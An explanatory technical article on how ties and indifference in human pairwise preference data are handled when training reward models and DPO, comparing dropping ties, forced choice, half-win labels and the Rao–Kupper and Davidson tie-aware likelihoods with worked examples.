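# Ties and indifference in the human preferences used to train reward models

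## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what can be done with a tie

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to reflect how good people would find that response. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train language models to give answers people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good short story or a tactful email, so developers train the reward model on human judgements instead. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

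People comparing two responses sometimes record a tie, a judgement that neither is better. Indifference, which means valuing both responses equally, is only one possible reason for a tie. Ties are fairly common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many votes it takes to tell two models apart, found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% where the models were closely matched. The standard way of training a reward model does not accommodate ties, so developers have to decide what to do with them.

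### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is a well-documented early case. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six. OpenAI encouraged the contractors to rank two responses equally when their quality seemed similar, but the paper's appendix reports that "ties were dropped."

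Other teams never let annotators choose a tie. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale of some early work, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Outsiders often can't tell which approach a given company takes. As of late 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data together with their methods for collecting it.

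People also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time. No set of scores could reproduce every judgment, so developers fit a model of the probability that a person will prefer one response to another.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

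P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that A beats B is σ(Δ), which means the log-odds of A beating B equal Δ. Developers train the network to lower the loss −log σ(Δ), averaged over all the pairs in the data, where Δ is now the winner's score minus the loser's.

| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
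|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A wider gap always lowers the loss on a pair with one recorded winner, so training on that pair alone would increase the gap without limit. Disagreement between people limits the gap. If 73% of people pick A and 27% pick B, the average loss is lowest at Δ = 1, where the predicted probability of A winning matches A's share of the votes.

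Few pairs, however, collect enough votes for the share to be meaningful. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that reward-model data typically contain each response in only one comparison. A reward model therefore has to generalise from similar pairs, and the label on one pair shifts the scores of responses in many others.

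Sun and colleagues also derive the Bradley–Terry formula from assumptions about people. Each response has a fixed value. Each person adds a private bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, these assumptions give exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Two responses can have equal value, in which case half of the people pick each. But no individual is ever undecided, because the two totals are almost never equal, so the model doesn't allow for the answer "neither".

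A comparison provides information only about the gap between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the gaps, so the model's predictions and loss stay the same. OpenAI's team had to set the zero point manually by shifting the scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. This matters for ties because two excellent answers can have a gap of zero, as can two useless ones, and comparing the two answers does not show whether they are excellent or useless.

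### What developers do with the scores

One use of the scores is to choose among several responses that a language model writes to the same prompt. The developers keep the response with the highest score. Meta did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), then trained the model further on the selected responses. Selection depends only on the order of the scores. If two responses are equally good but the reward model scores them 0.01 apart, the higher-scoring one is chosen over the other, just as it would be with a gap of 3.

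Developers can also train the language model directly to score well, by reinforcement learning. Left unchecked, such training tends to find responses that score highly without being good. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Here the size of the gap matters as well as its sign. At the optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β).

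Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Its derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, runs the result about the optimum backwards. If π is the model after training and π₀ the model before it, then the reward for which π would be optimal is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], plus a term that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y. That extra term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the gap:

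Δ = β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)].

DPO puts this Δ into the same loss, −log σ(Δ), so the language model learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its own probabilities act as an implicit reward, and everything about ties and reward gaps therefore applies to DPO too. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B produces a gap of only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53.5% chance that A wins.

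### Four things to do with a tie

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives a good example of a pair of responses that could well be a tie, taken from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. Response A asks, "What kind of running are you interested in?" Response B asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset records A as the winner, but ten reward models that another group trained on the data scored A only 0.0027 higher on average, which corresponds to a 50.07% chance that A is preferred.

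Suppose an annotator looks at these two replies and finds neither better.

- Dropping ties removes the pair. The reward model trains on clear pairs alone, those with a recorded winner, and nothing in this pair pulls its gap toward zero or anywhere else.
- Forced choice denies the annotator the option of a tie. The annotator must name A or B, the pair stays in the data, and training widens the gap in whichever direction the annotator happened to go.
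- The half-win rule keeps the tie and gives the pair a label of 0.5, half a win for each side. The loss becomes −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), which is lowest at Δ = 0.
- A tie-aware likelihood replaces the two outcomes of Bradley–Terry with three: win, loss and tie. A tie is most probable when the gap is small, so a recorded tie draws the two scores together. A tie parameter, ν, sets how often evenly matched responses tie.

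Developers use all four. *Llama 2* describes a "forced choice" along with a question about how much better the winner is, and the lowest answer is "negligibly better/unsure". *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole models rather than single responses, counts a tie as both a win and a loss. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video by fitting a tie-aware likelihood.

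Votes from many people show how much the treatments of ties differ. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 50 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 see no difference. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the formulas.

| Treatment | What the model trains on | Gap that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping ties | 50 wins for A, 20 for B | 0.92 |
| Forced choice, if the undecided split evenly | 65 wins for A, 35 for B | 0.62 |
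| Half-win rule | 65 wins for A, 35 for B | 0.62 |
| Tie-aware likelihood | 50 wins for A, 20 for B, 30 ties | 0.69 or 0.92, depending on the formula |

Dropping ties and forcing a choice have different effects, though papers often conflate them because both leave a dataset with no ties. Dropping excludes undecided people, so the reward gap depends only on those who had a preference. Forced choice counts the undecided as coin flips, which brings the split closer to even and shrinks the gap. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of A over B by about 9,500 under dropping and by about 490 under forced choice.

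Forced choice and the half-win rule give the same result on average as long as undecided people choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response, or the one on the left, forced choice treats that tendency as a preference, while the half-win rule does not.

Dropping ties is easily confused with forcing a choice. Liu and colleagues warn in their abstract of bias from "disregarding ties", but their analysis assumes that annotators who see a tie must name a winner and do so at random, which is forced choice. Their theorem that the learned gap comes out too small doesn't carry over to data with the ties dropped. A similar caution applies to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), who test adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Each of their tied pairs still has a nominal winner, so the test compares dropping ties with something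 close to forced choice.

A pipeline can also force annotators to choose and then drop ties that appear when their grades are combined. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Annotators chose from six grades, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. For each pair, the team averaged the three annotations that agreed most and rounded the result. Some pairs came out at zero, meaning a tie, and the team left them out of reward-model training.

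Two other proposals do more than relabel the tie. One is to ask annotators how much better the winner is (a graded preference) or to have them score each response on its own (an absolute rating). The other is to use ties to teach the reward model what to ignore, by training it on pairs that differ only in some irrelevant respect.

### What a tie may record

The best treatment depends partly on why the person declined to pick a winner. There are at least five possible reasons:

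- The two responses are worth the same to the person.
- One is better, but by too little to notice. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to a 1967 paper by Rao and Kupper, who supposed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold.
- The person lacks the knowledge to judge, as with two proofs in an unfamiliar field.
- Each response has strengths that the person can't weigh against the other's. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations told contractors to mark a tie when two outputs were flawed in different ways and it was unclear which flaw would do more harm.
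- Both responses are bad.

Interfaces vary widely in how well they separate these reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The team applied the half-win rule to the "equally good" pairs and dropped the pairs people could not compare. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". The *Llama 2* scheme uses one label for both a tiny difference and uncertainty, so nobody can separate the two afterwards.

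### Where the views part

The rival treatments rest on different answers to four questions.

- Does a tie mean equal quality? If it usually does, the pair holds real information about the reward, namely that the gap is near zero. If it mostly reflects confusion or haste, a developer loses little by throwing it away.
- Does dropping ties distort the learned reward? In the example of 100 votes, one tie-aware formula agrees with dropping and the other gives a smaller gap, so the answer turns on how ties come about.
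- What happens to calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and the rates at which people choose? A reward model that has only ever seen clear pairs may or may not predict something near 50% for two responses that people find equal.
- Does dropping ties worsen overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls? It could do so if the reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, because training would then chase differences that people don't care about.

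## The case for discarding ties

Developers who discard ties usually also discard close pairs, where the annotator picked a winner that was only slightly better. Most of the evidence for discarding concerns close pairs, and very little concerns recorded ties. An argument that works for close pairs can fail for ties.

### What developers keep

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that annotators compared responses from two different models and rated the winner "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", with no option for a tie. Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO stage on pairs with the top two grades, and discarded pairs with similar responses. An annotator with no preference would most naturally have picked a low grade, so this rule probably removed most of the hidden ties. It also removed pairs in which annotators saw a real but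 slight difference.

More recent pipelines often use a model to score responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. It paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the difference was at least 2. Four responses with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 therefore produced no pair. For one set of maths problems, the smaller of the report's two models had 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort, 5,000 at medium and only 874 at high. Perhaps the responses with more reasoning were mostly right and so received similar scores, though limits on response length may also have reduced the number of pairs.

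Two papers from April 2026 follow similar rules. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from documents, scores responses out of 1,000. Even when one response in a pair reaches 900, it requires a 200-point difference between the two scores to exclude "ambiguous choices". *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) also pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and filters out pairs with equal scores.

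A tie in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline is two equal whole numbers from a scoring model. It doesn't show that a person would be indifferent.

### Coin flips in the training data

The usual complaint about close pairs is that their labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better of two responses 88% of the time when the true gap in quality is 2, but only 55% when it is 0.2. Sun and colleagues make the weaker assumption that annotators' accuracy is 50% when there is no gap and rises as the gap grows. In their worked example, both responses come from the same language model and their quality follows a bell curve. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when annotator skill and the spread of quality are at their lowest settings, and 84.3% when both are at their highest.

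Real data show the same pattern. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. They used the model's scores to estimate the preference gap between the two responses in each of 512 pairs, then had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

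The noise argument is a good reason to distrust the winner of a close pair but a much weaker reason to discard a recorded tie, because an annotator who records a tie hasn't picked a winner at random. It therefore applies better to Llama 3, whose annotators couldn't declare a tie, than to InstructGPT, whose contractors could rank two responses equally. A better defence of dropping recorded ties is that, under one tie-aware formula, the remaining pairs give the same gap between responses without them.

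Random labels on tied pairs also do limited harm when there are many similar pairs, because they cancel out and pull the difference in predicted reward toward zero, which is correct for equal responses. Dropping close pairs therefore helps a developer with few labels more than one with many.

### How much one pair can teach

The second argument is that a pair with a wide gap teaches more per label. Lin and colleagues give a mathematical version of it. Suppose a share p of people would pick response A. The ideal loss would weight a win for A by p and a win for B by 1 − p, but a single label puts all the weight on the recorded winner. Lin and colleagues write the mean squared difference between the two losses as

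[Var(p) + (1 − average p)²] × average Δ².

The first factor is small when p is high and varies little from pair to pair, so they recommend data with large, consistent gaps.

The formula multiplies two averages as if p and Δ were unrelated, but under Bradley–Terry p equals σ(Δ). For a pair with p = 0.5 and Δ = 0, both losses are 0.69, so the difference between them is zero. The conclusion is better supported for the gradient, which is what changes the model. The ideal gradient for that pair is zero, while a single label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 that pushes the gap up or down. The typical difference between the two gradients shrinks as the gap widens.

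But a developer who cares about the size of the reward gap between two responses learns more from close pairs. Sun and colleagues show that the error in the estimated gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer one response to the other. If the predicted probability is off by one percentage point, the gap is off by 0.04 when people split evenly, by 0.21 when 95% agree and by about 1 when 99% agree. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses "relatively close in reward".

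Lin and colleagues tested their recommendation by training new reward models on only the pairs whose two responses the first reward model had scored furthest apart. They then trained language models against each reward model and used GPT-4 to compare those models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data. The table gives the best result for each method and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

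| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, trained by DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Each win rate is based on about 512 comparisons, so luck alone moves it by a couple of points. On Mistral, a random 60% of the data beat the full set by 4.5 points, which gives some idea of how much luck can affect the results. Gains of about 10 points on Llama 2 and Mistral are harder to attribute to luck. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, and the resulting reward models did worse than chance.

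However, the filtered reward models' accuracy at picking the winner in test pairs stayed about level, while their predicted probabilities rose. The language models still improved, possibly because wider gaps in the scores gave reinforcement learning a stronger signal.

Filtering out too much data can also hurt performance. Results were generally best with 50% to 60% of the data and got worse with less, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference". This is plausible because they measured the gap with a reward model, which may score two responses alike because they are equally good or because it can't detect the difference. For example, one of two long, fluent answers might have a wrong date in the middle. If the first reward model misses the error, the filter drops the pair, and the second reward model can't learn from it.

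Meta had a related problem with coding examples for Llama 3, which were single responses rather than comparisons. Keeping only the examples with perfect scores lowered benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts. Meta recovered the performance by revising responses to some of the hardest problems until they passed.

The wide gap between the preferred and rejected responses may not be what helps. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and much less on the quality of the rejected one. Pairing the best of four samples with the worst selects for both a wide gap and a good preferred response, so the method's success doesn't show which one mattered. If it was the quality of the preferred response, two excellent answers that tie would still be useful training data, and the LLM-jp-4 rule discards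 them.

### Difficult pairs are not the same as ties

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for discarding pairs that are too hard for the model being trained. They split a dataset in half, trained a model by DPO on one half and measured its loss on the other. After repeating this three times, they ranked every pair by average loss and trained a new model on the easiest half.

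On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, this raised the win rate of Mistral 7B from 12.5% to 28.9% and that of Llama 3 8B from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method favours longer responses, and correcting for length reduced the gains to 12 and 6.7 percentage points. Larger models handled more difficult data. In a separate experiment, the best share to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

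Gao and colleagues also checked whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. This makes systematic mislabelling unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels were random, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

The link between difficulty and ties is also weak because the most difficult pairs are those where the model confidently disagrees with the label. A pair has a loss of 0.69 when the model assigns it a gap of zero, and a higher loss means that the model prefers the response that the label rejects. Gao and colleagues compared difficulty with the score differences that GPT-4 and a separate reward model gave to the same pairs, and the distributions for easy and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Their cut probably removes many near-ties, but it also removes many pairs with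 an obvious winner.

Discarding difficult pairs also removes useful training examples, often including mathematical problems. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after ordinary DPO, but 14.5% after training on only the easiest half of the data. Part of the drop came from correct answers given in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

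Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, as measured by an existing DPO-trained model. Across four datasets, this beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases. They reason that the gradient from a pair is proportional to σ(−Δ), where Δ is the gap, so it is largest for small gaps: σ(−Δ) is 0.5 when the gap is zero and falls toward zero as the gap widens.

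The two papers disagree more directly than they appear to, because DPO's loss is −log σ(Δ), so the pairs with the highest loss are the pairs with the smallest gaps. Gao and colleagues discard those pairs, while Qi and colleagues train only on them. However, Gao and colleagues measure difficulty with copies of the model they intend to train, whereas Qi and colleagues typically use a different model that has already been through preference training. That might explain the disagreement, but the two papers don't establish whether it does.

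The result of Qi and colleagues also does not show that near-ties are valuable. They rank gaps by signed value, so a gap of −3 counts as smaller than a gap of 0. If the selecting model ranks more than a tenth of the pairs backwards, the chosen tenth contains only such pairs and excludes the ones with gaps closest to zero.

### When the right order is enough

A more principled defence is that reward models are used to pick the best of several responses, which depends only on the order of their scores. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that when two responses differ in quality, it must score the better one higher. Two equally good responses have no right order, and choosing either one does no harm, so on this view a reward model has nothing to learn from a tie.

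Sun and colleagues prove that agreeing with noisy labels can be enough for a model to order pairs correctly. Suppose the model agrees with the labels at least 1 − δε of the time, for small numbers δ and ε, and annotators are right at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε of the time, except on a share κ of pairs that are harder to judge. Then the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs correctly.

These conditions are demanding. With δ and ε both at 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators have to be right 97.3% of the time, which requires a gap of about 3.6 under Bradley–Terry. The guarantee is then 75% minus κ. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so on data like theirs κ would cover most pairs and the guarantee would be weak. A real reward model may do much better than this minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

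Tie labels can also affect how a reward model ranks the tied responses against others. Suppose A and B are equally good, with a true value of 0, and C is better, at 0.5. A reward model not trained on the tie between A and B might score A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. Ranking B above A does no harm, but the model also ranks B above C, which is better. A tie label on A and B would have pulled B's score down toward A's and might have prevented this error.

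The larger difficulty is that ranking responses correctly is enough only for some uses. Sun and colleagues mention two. One is choosing among samples, and the other is contextual bandits, a simple setting where each choice earns an immediate reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. With β at 0.1, a false gap of 0.3 between two equally good responses would multiply the odds of one over the other by 20, for no benefit. The results of Lin and colleagues also suggest that gap sizes matter, since their language models improved while the reward models' accuracy at picking winners barely changed.

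### Dropping exact ties

Few experiments compare dropping recorded ties with keeping them while holding everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to plain DPO lowered performance, but their test was closer to forced choice.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison from a different field, the training of world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. A simulated judge preferred whichever of two predictions was closer to the truth. The experiments either excluded exact ties, where both predictions were equally far off, or labelled them 0.5. They covered a maze, a sliding-tile puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban, with 10,000 labels and five runs per setting.

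Including ties had a small and inconsistent effect. The largest difference was on Sokoban, where it cut the average prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 with a uniform sample of training pairs. When the team instead concentrated on cases where the model was uncertain, including ties raised the error from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences in the experiment fell within the margins of error.

The comparison involved no people and its judge never guessed, so it can't show what happens with human ties or language-model rewards. It does suggest that excluding exact ties can do little harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept exclusion as their default because it avoids "uninformative gradient signal", although they also say the 0.5 label pushes the model to treat both predictions as equally likely.

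## The case for giving ties their own probability

The argument for keeping ties is older than reward models. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper argued, in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, that a model that doesn't allow ties discards some of the information undecided judges provide. They proposed a likelihood that gives ties their own probability and is fitted to every comparison, including the ties. Most of the theory behind it comes from experiments on taste, smell and touch, where judges often can't tell two samples apart.

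### A small gap is not a zero gap

Economists generally assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't discriminate perfectly between utilities. In his example, which Suzuki (2010) reproduces in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser’s Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, starting with one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube more to each cup than to the one before. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next, which makes 400 ties in a row, but prefers the first cup to the last.

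Luce called a pattern of preferences like this a semiorder. Suzuki gives the theorem, due to Scott and Suppes, that makes it usable. For a finite set of options, a person's preferences form a semiorder exactly when there is a value u for each option and a fixed positive threshold δ such that the person prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

The threshold is a version of what psychologists call the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect.

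A training rule that forced the score gap to zero on every tie would give all 401 cups the same score. A tie-aware likelihood avoids this because it makes ties more probable as the gap shrinks, without requiring the gap to be zero. Suppose the first and last cups are 4 points apart, so that neighbouring cups differ by 0.01. Under the Rao–Kupper model below, with evenly matched cups tying half the time, the probability of all 400 ties is less than 1% lower than it would be if the cups were identical. One clear preference for the first cup over the last easily outweighs that reduction.

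In a semiorder, a person notices a given difference either every time or never. Real judges are less consistent. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) compares Luce's 1956 semiorder theory with his 1959 theory, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to its utility and so sometimes pick the worse one by mistake. Horan faults the 1956 theory for not predicting what indifferent people do when they have to choose, and the 1959 theory for giving even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. Bradley–Terry is the 1959 theory applied to two options. The Rao–Kupper model adds noise to a threshold, while Davidson's model starts from the axiom behind the 1959 theory.

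### Rao–Kupper: a threshold with noise

The first step was to add a threshold to a model that already had noise. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, did this for the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model, in which the difference a judge perceives is the true difference plus normally distributed noise. The dissertation criticizes existing methods for forbidding ties, ignoring them, or dividing them "equally or randomly" between the two items, which are close to the methods developers use now. In its model, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t. Glenn and David published this model in 1960.

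Rao and Kupper made the same change to Bradley–Terry, where the noise follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. The choice of distribution makes little practical difference. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, compares it to choosing between logit and probit regression and reports that the two give very similar results.

The derivation is short. Let Δ be the true gap between A and B, let ε be the judge's logistic noise, and let α be the threshold, which is zero or more. The judge perceives Δ + ε and answers as follows:

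- A is better, if Δ + ε is above α.
- B is better, if Δ + ε is below −α.
- Neither is better, if it falls between the two.

The chance that logistic noise exceeds α − Δ is σ(Δ − α). Writing ν for e^α, so that α = log ν and ν is at least 1, gives

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log ν)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins).

The last line is 1 minus the first two. When ν = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have probability zero, and the model is Bradley–Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν = 3.

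The threshold, log ν, is in the same units as the scores, which gives the scores a meaning they don't have under Bradley–Terry. For example, a gap of 2 log ν is two thresholds wide. The economics paper *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* makes the related argument that choice data in general contain far more information than standard economic models use, because people notice only increases that are large enough.

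### Davidson: a tie as a third option

Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom rather than a threshold. The axiom requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. If "tie" is just another option, then offering it shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B.

Write λ for e raised to a response's score, so that λ_A/λ_B = e^Δ. The axiom requires P(A wins)/P(B wins) = λ_A/λ_B, which means that the two probabilities are kλ_A and kλ_B for some number k. The axiom doesn't determine how often ties occur, so Davidson added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

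P(tie) = 2ν √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)) = 2νk √(λ_A λ_B).

The three probabilities have to sum to 1, and this fixes k:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B)).

In this model ν can be zero or any positive number, and ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry. Equally good responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so they tie half the time when ν = 1. Many texts leave the 2 out of the formula, which doubles their value of ν. The formula is equivalent to treating a tie as a third response alongside A and B, with a score equal to the average of their scores plus log(2ν).

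The geometric mean is the weaker part of the argument. It sensibly makes ties most common between equally strong options and rare as the gap widens, but many other formulas would do the same. Davidson chose it because it seemed desirable and did not derive it from an account of how a judge decides.

### The same gap under both models

Suppose equally good responses tie half the time, so ν is 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in Davidson's. At a gap of 1, Bradley–Terry gives A a 73% chance of winning. The table shows the probabilities of the three outcomes at this gap and others.

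| Gap | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948, 0.046, 0.006 | 0.776, 0.210, 0.014 |

Under Rao–Kupper, the threshold is log 3, or about 1.10, so a gap of 1 gives P(A wins) = σ(1 − 1.10) = 0.475 and P(B wins) = σ(−1 − 1.10) = 0.109. Under Davidson, dividing the numerator and denominator by λ_A gives P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−1) + 2e^(−1/2)) = 1/2.58 = 0.387.

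The odds of a win over a loss also differ. They are 2.7 to 1 under Davidson, as under Bradley–Terry, because the choice axiom requires it, and 4.4 to 1 under Rao–Kupper. Rao–Kupper's threshold turns some of both responses' wins into ties, but it removes a larger fraction of B's, because a judge needs a lot of noise to see B, the worse response, as noticeably better.

### How a tie changes the scores

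Bhamidipaty and colleagues excluded ties from training partly because they expected ties to add an uninformative gradient. In a tie-aware model, a tie's gradient is zero only when the two scores already match. Otherwise, it pulls the scores together, more strongly the further apart they are.

The strength of the pull is the slope of log P(tie) with respect to the gap. For Davidson's model its size is

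sinh(Δ/2) / (2 cosh(Δ/2) + 2ν),

and for Rao–Kupper it is σ(log ν + Δ) − σ(log ν − Δ). Both are zero at Δ = 0 and grow steadily from there. The table compares them with the opposite push from a recorded win for A, again with equal responses tying half the time.

| Gap | Pull of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Pull of a tie, Davidson | Push of a win, Rao–Kupper | Push of a win, Davidson | Push of a win, Bradley–Terry |
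|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues derived these slopes to use both models in DPO, and they describe Rao–Kupper's pull as the more aggressive. It levels off at 1, while Davidson's levels off at 0.5, whatever the value of ν, so a mistaken tie between a good answer and a terrible one has a limited effect on training.

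The last three columns show that a clear win counts for more in a tie-aware model than in Bradley–Terry once the gap is above zero, and in the Rao–Kupper model even at zero. The judge could have declared a tie, so choosing a winner is further evidence that the difference was large enough to notice.

### Estimating the tie parameter

Both models add a number that has to be estimated. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores and ν together to make the recorded wins, losses and ties as probable as possible. In a reward model, this means training one more number alongside the network's weights, which adds negligible computation.

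For a single pair with many votes, the answer has a closed form. If W, L and T are the shares of wins, losses and ties for A, then Davidson's model gives

Δ = log(W/L) and ν = T / (2√(WL)).

With logit p standing for log[p/(1 − p)], the Rao–Kupper model gives

Δ = ½(logit W − logit L) and log ν = −½(logit W + logit L).

In the earlier example of 100 votes, with 50 for A, 20 for B and 30 ties, Davidson's model gives the gap of 0.92, with ν at 0.47, and Rao–Kupper gives the gap of 0.69, with ν at 2. Both models fit these votes exactly, so testing which is right requires fitting each model to many pairs with a single ν.

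In an experiment published in 1958, thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reports that the papers by Glenn and David, by Rao and Kupper, and by Davidson all used this experiment as their illustration. It also prints the full results, in which 43 of the 300 judgements are "no preference". Fitting the two models to those results by maximum likelihood gives a ν of about 0.20 for Davidson and about 1.45 for Rao–Kupper. These values correspond to similar tie rates for equally good ribbons, 17% and 18% respectively. Under Rao–Kupper, the best and worst ribbons are about 2.2 points apart, which is six times the threshold.

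Chen and colleagues fixed ν by hand instead. They assumed that equally good outputs tie half the time and set ν to 3 and 1. This assumption was reasonable for their translation data, where they had constructed one tied pair for every clear pair. It is harder to defend for their summarisation data, where about 15% of pairs were ties, although the right value also depends on how close the other pairs were.

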